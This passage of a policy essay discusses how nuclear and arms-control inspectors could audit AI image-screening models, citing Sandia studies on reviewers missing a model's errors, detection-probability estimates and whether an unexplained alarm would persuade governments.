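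Whether staff can audit 10% of the dismissed images depends on how many there are. At the storage hall, 10% is 980 pictures, which a reviewer can manage. For the set of a million satellite images, 10% of those dismissed would be about 98,000, which is 49 times as many as the staff can check.

For large collections, inspectors can instead rely on buildings staying in place. If the million images cover 1,000 sites, inspectors can open one randomly chosen image of each site, which uses half of their 2,000 checks. Any image they open will show an enrichment hall that stands all year, but it usually won't show a launcher that leaves cover for one day in 50.

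As with random remeasurement, inspectors should choose the sample only after the images have arrived. The audit can still miss a violation. If 28 of the dismissed pictures at the storage hall showed one, a 10% sample would miss all 28 about 5% of the time.

All of these percentages hold only if a person who opens an incriminating image recognises what it shows. Experiments at Sandia suggest that people sometimes fail to, especially when they know that the model found nothing.

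### How reviewers respond to a model's mistakes

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested this with a simple search task. They recruited people online, paid them two dollars each, and analysed the results of 1,435 participants in five experiments. Each participant looked at 120 cloudy grey images of ten letters and decided whether each image contained a perfect T. The other letters were Ts with an off-centre crossbar, which looked a little like Ls. In most of the experiments, 60% of the images contained a perfect T.

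In the first experiment, participants worked without help. They answered correctly 80% of the time and found about 74% of the Ts. In the other four, a blue box marked the letter that a model had supposedly identified as a T. Matzen and colleagues actually placed the boxes themselves so that they could control how often the "model" was wrong and in what way. They told participants that the "model" might make mistakes.

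Even a poor model improved the overall results. With a model that was right only half the time, participants in the second experiment answered 87% of the questions correctly, and with one that was right 95% of the time, they reached 97%. But they did badly on the images where the model had missed a T, and these are the images that matter if a state is trying to fool it. The table shows how often participants noticed such a T:

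| Experiment | Model 70% accurate | Model 80% accurate | Model 90% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed errors, more experienced online workers | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Misses were the model's only errors | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| Instructions stressed classifying every image correctly | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Instructions stressed the images without a T | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Instructions warned that the model might miss a T | 30% | 31% | 32% |

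All of these figures are below the 74% that people achieved with no model. An explicit warning about misses made no significant difference. Participants did better when the instructions stressed classifying the images without a T correctly, because they then searched the images that had no box. False alarms were usually easier to spot, since participants only had to examine the letter inside the box.

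Participants' beliefs about the model's accuracy also mattered. Among those whose model was right half the time, people who overestimated it answered correctly on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for people who judged its accuracy correctly. Managers who advertise a tool as nearly perfect may therefore make its errors harder to catch.

The low figures probably overstate the problem for professional inspectors. Matzen and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 60% overall, but a participant who never searched and simply agreed with a 70% accurate model would have passed. Some participants may have missed Ts because they wanted to finish quickly. But participants at least saw every image, whereas an analyst may never open one that the software has screened out.

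Sandia also tested a task closer to safeguards. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people looked for hyperboloid cooling towers in real photographs that also contained smokestacks, windmills and steam plumes. The simulated model's suggestions were right 80% of the time. Online participants made more mistakes with a wrong suggestion than with no suggestion. Correct suggestions helped a small group of nuclear experts from Sandia, and wrong ones did not hurt their performance.

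This is encouraging, but the group was small, and the experts were looking for a structure they knew well. Gastelum and colleagues expect experts will sometimes have to judge unfamiliar equipment and may then behave more like novices. A state that enriched uranium in an unusual way would put them in that position. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (2022) likewise found different patterns in the letter and safeguards tasks, and recommends testing each tool in the setting where people will use it.

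The simplest precaution in a random audit is to hide the model's verdict from the reviewer. Suppose the model dismisses 20 incriminating images and the audit samples 10% of images. If the reviewer recognises 74% of the incriminating images they open, as people did when searching alone, the chance of detection is 79%. If the reviewer knows that the model dismissed the images and recognises only 52%, the chance is 66%. With five incriminating images instead of 20, the chances are 32% and 23%. Inspectors can also add old pictures of known violations to the sample to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they miss.

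Like Sokolov, Gastelum and colleagues would accept more false alarms to avoid misses, which are harder for people to correct. That is good advice as long as reviewers can check every alarm. Once they can't, each additional false alarm takes time away from checking a true one, and it becomes easier to flood the reviewers. Matzen and colleagues cite earlier research in which frequent false alarms slowed people down and led to more errors even when the alerts were accurate. The right threshold for raising an alarm therefore depends on how many reviewers an agency can afford as well as on the model's accuracy.

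### How much cheating a treaty has to catch

*Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools* reports that the IAEA has said it has zero tolerance for misses by some of its machine-learning tools. No model can meet this standard with certainty unless it flags everything. The agency's broader aim is more modest, and *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) describes it as the timely detection of a diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. Verification between nuclear powers instead aims to judge whether the other side's behaviour is consistent with the agreed limits.

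The smallest violation that inspectors must catch depends on what weapons the state already has. Ten extra missiles would hardly change the balance between two states that may each deploy 700 missiles and bombers, but a single bomb would transform the position of a state that had none. The argument that a violation must be large to be useful is therefore stronger for arms limits than for safeguards, where 8 kilograms of plutonium already counts as significant.

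Inspectors also have to detect the violation early enough for governments to respond. Suppose they have a 10% chance of noticing a violation in any month, and the state halves this to 5% by fooling their model. If the months are independent, the chance that they have noticed it by a given time is:

| Time since the violation began | Model working | Model fooled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 27% | 14% |
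| 1 year | 72% | 46% |
| 3 years | 98% | 84% |

If a state builds up missiles over three years, fooling the model mostly delays detection. Inspectors would probably be too late even with a working model if the state needed only three months to turn diverted material into a weapon. AI is not the main problem then, and a treaty would do more by keeping the material out of reach or having inspectors present all the time. The figures for three years are somewhat too high because the months are not fully independent.

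If verification had to catch any cheating, every treaty would look unverifiable, including those without AI. Panda warns that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. But if verification only has to catch significant cheating, states can argue about what is significant, and a state can commit several small violations that add up. Negotiators can reduce both problems by agreeing in advance how many missiles, or how much material, would count as a serious breach, and how quickly inspectors must be able to detect it.

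### Would an unexplained alarm persuade anyone?

If a model correctly reports a violation but nobody can explain how it reached its verdict, other governments would have good reason to hesitate, because even a fairly accurate model can raise mostly false alarms. If 1% of sites hide a violation, and the model flags 80% of those sites and 2% of the rest, a government that made an accusation on every alarm would be wrong about 71% of the time.

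A new photograph of a flagged site could provide stronger evidence. Suppose such photographs show clear signs of a violation at 90% of guilty sites and seem to show them at 1% of innocent ones. If the photograph shows these signs, the probability of a violation rises from 29% to about 97%. Inspectors use the model to choose where to point the camera, and they can show the picture to anyone. This use of AI fits the IAEA's rule that AI may prioritise information but not recommend safeguards conclusions. The approach fails when no second source exists, for instance because the launchers have gone or the state refuses a visit.

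A little evidence suggests that officials may trust an alarm less if it comes only from a machine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) reports on a tabletop exercise about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, in which players had more confidence in advice from people than in advice from machines. The players were making decisions about nuclear forces, not judging treaty compliance, so the result may not carry over. If it does, this distrust of machines offers some protection against false accusations, but it also helps a guilty state that wants others to ignore a correct alarm.

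*China develops world's first nuclear warhead detector to identify decoys* (Donlon, 2025) quotes the developers of a Chinese AI model for recognising warheads as saying that they can't disclose specific data about warheads and component designs because the information is classified. If such a model called an American warhead a decoy, the United States could not check whether the warhead or the training data was at fault. Joint training on simulated measurements, which the developers propose, would help only if both sides accepted the simulations.

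It may also matter who presents the finding. AMC Insights (2026), a publication hosted by Uppsala University, reports that states inspect each other in 95% of the past bilateral treaties it examined, while an institution carries out inspections in 47.4% of the multilateral ones. It argues that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. An alarm from the IAEA's model might therefore persuade more governments than the same alarm from an American intelligence agency, although the agency could be better at hiding its model from the inspected state.

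UNIDIR (2025) counts political judgement among the traditional elements of verification, along with national technical means and cooperative procedures. Better explanations of a model's output would help governments that are trying to make that judgement honestly, but would do less to persuade the accused state's allies, who may find reasons to reject even a clear photograph.
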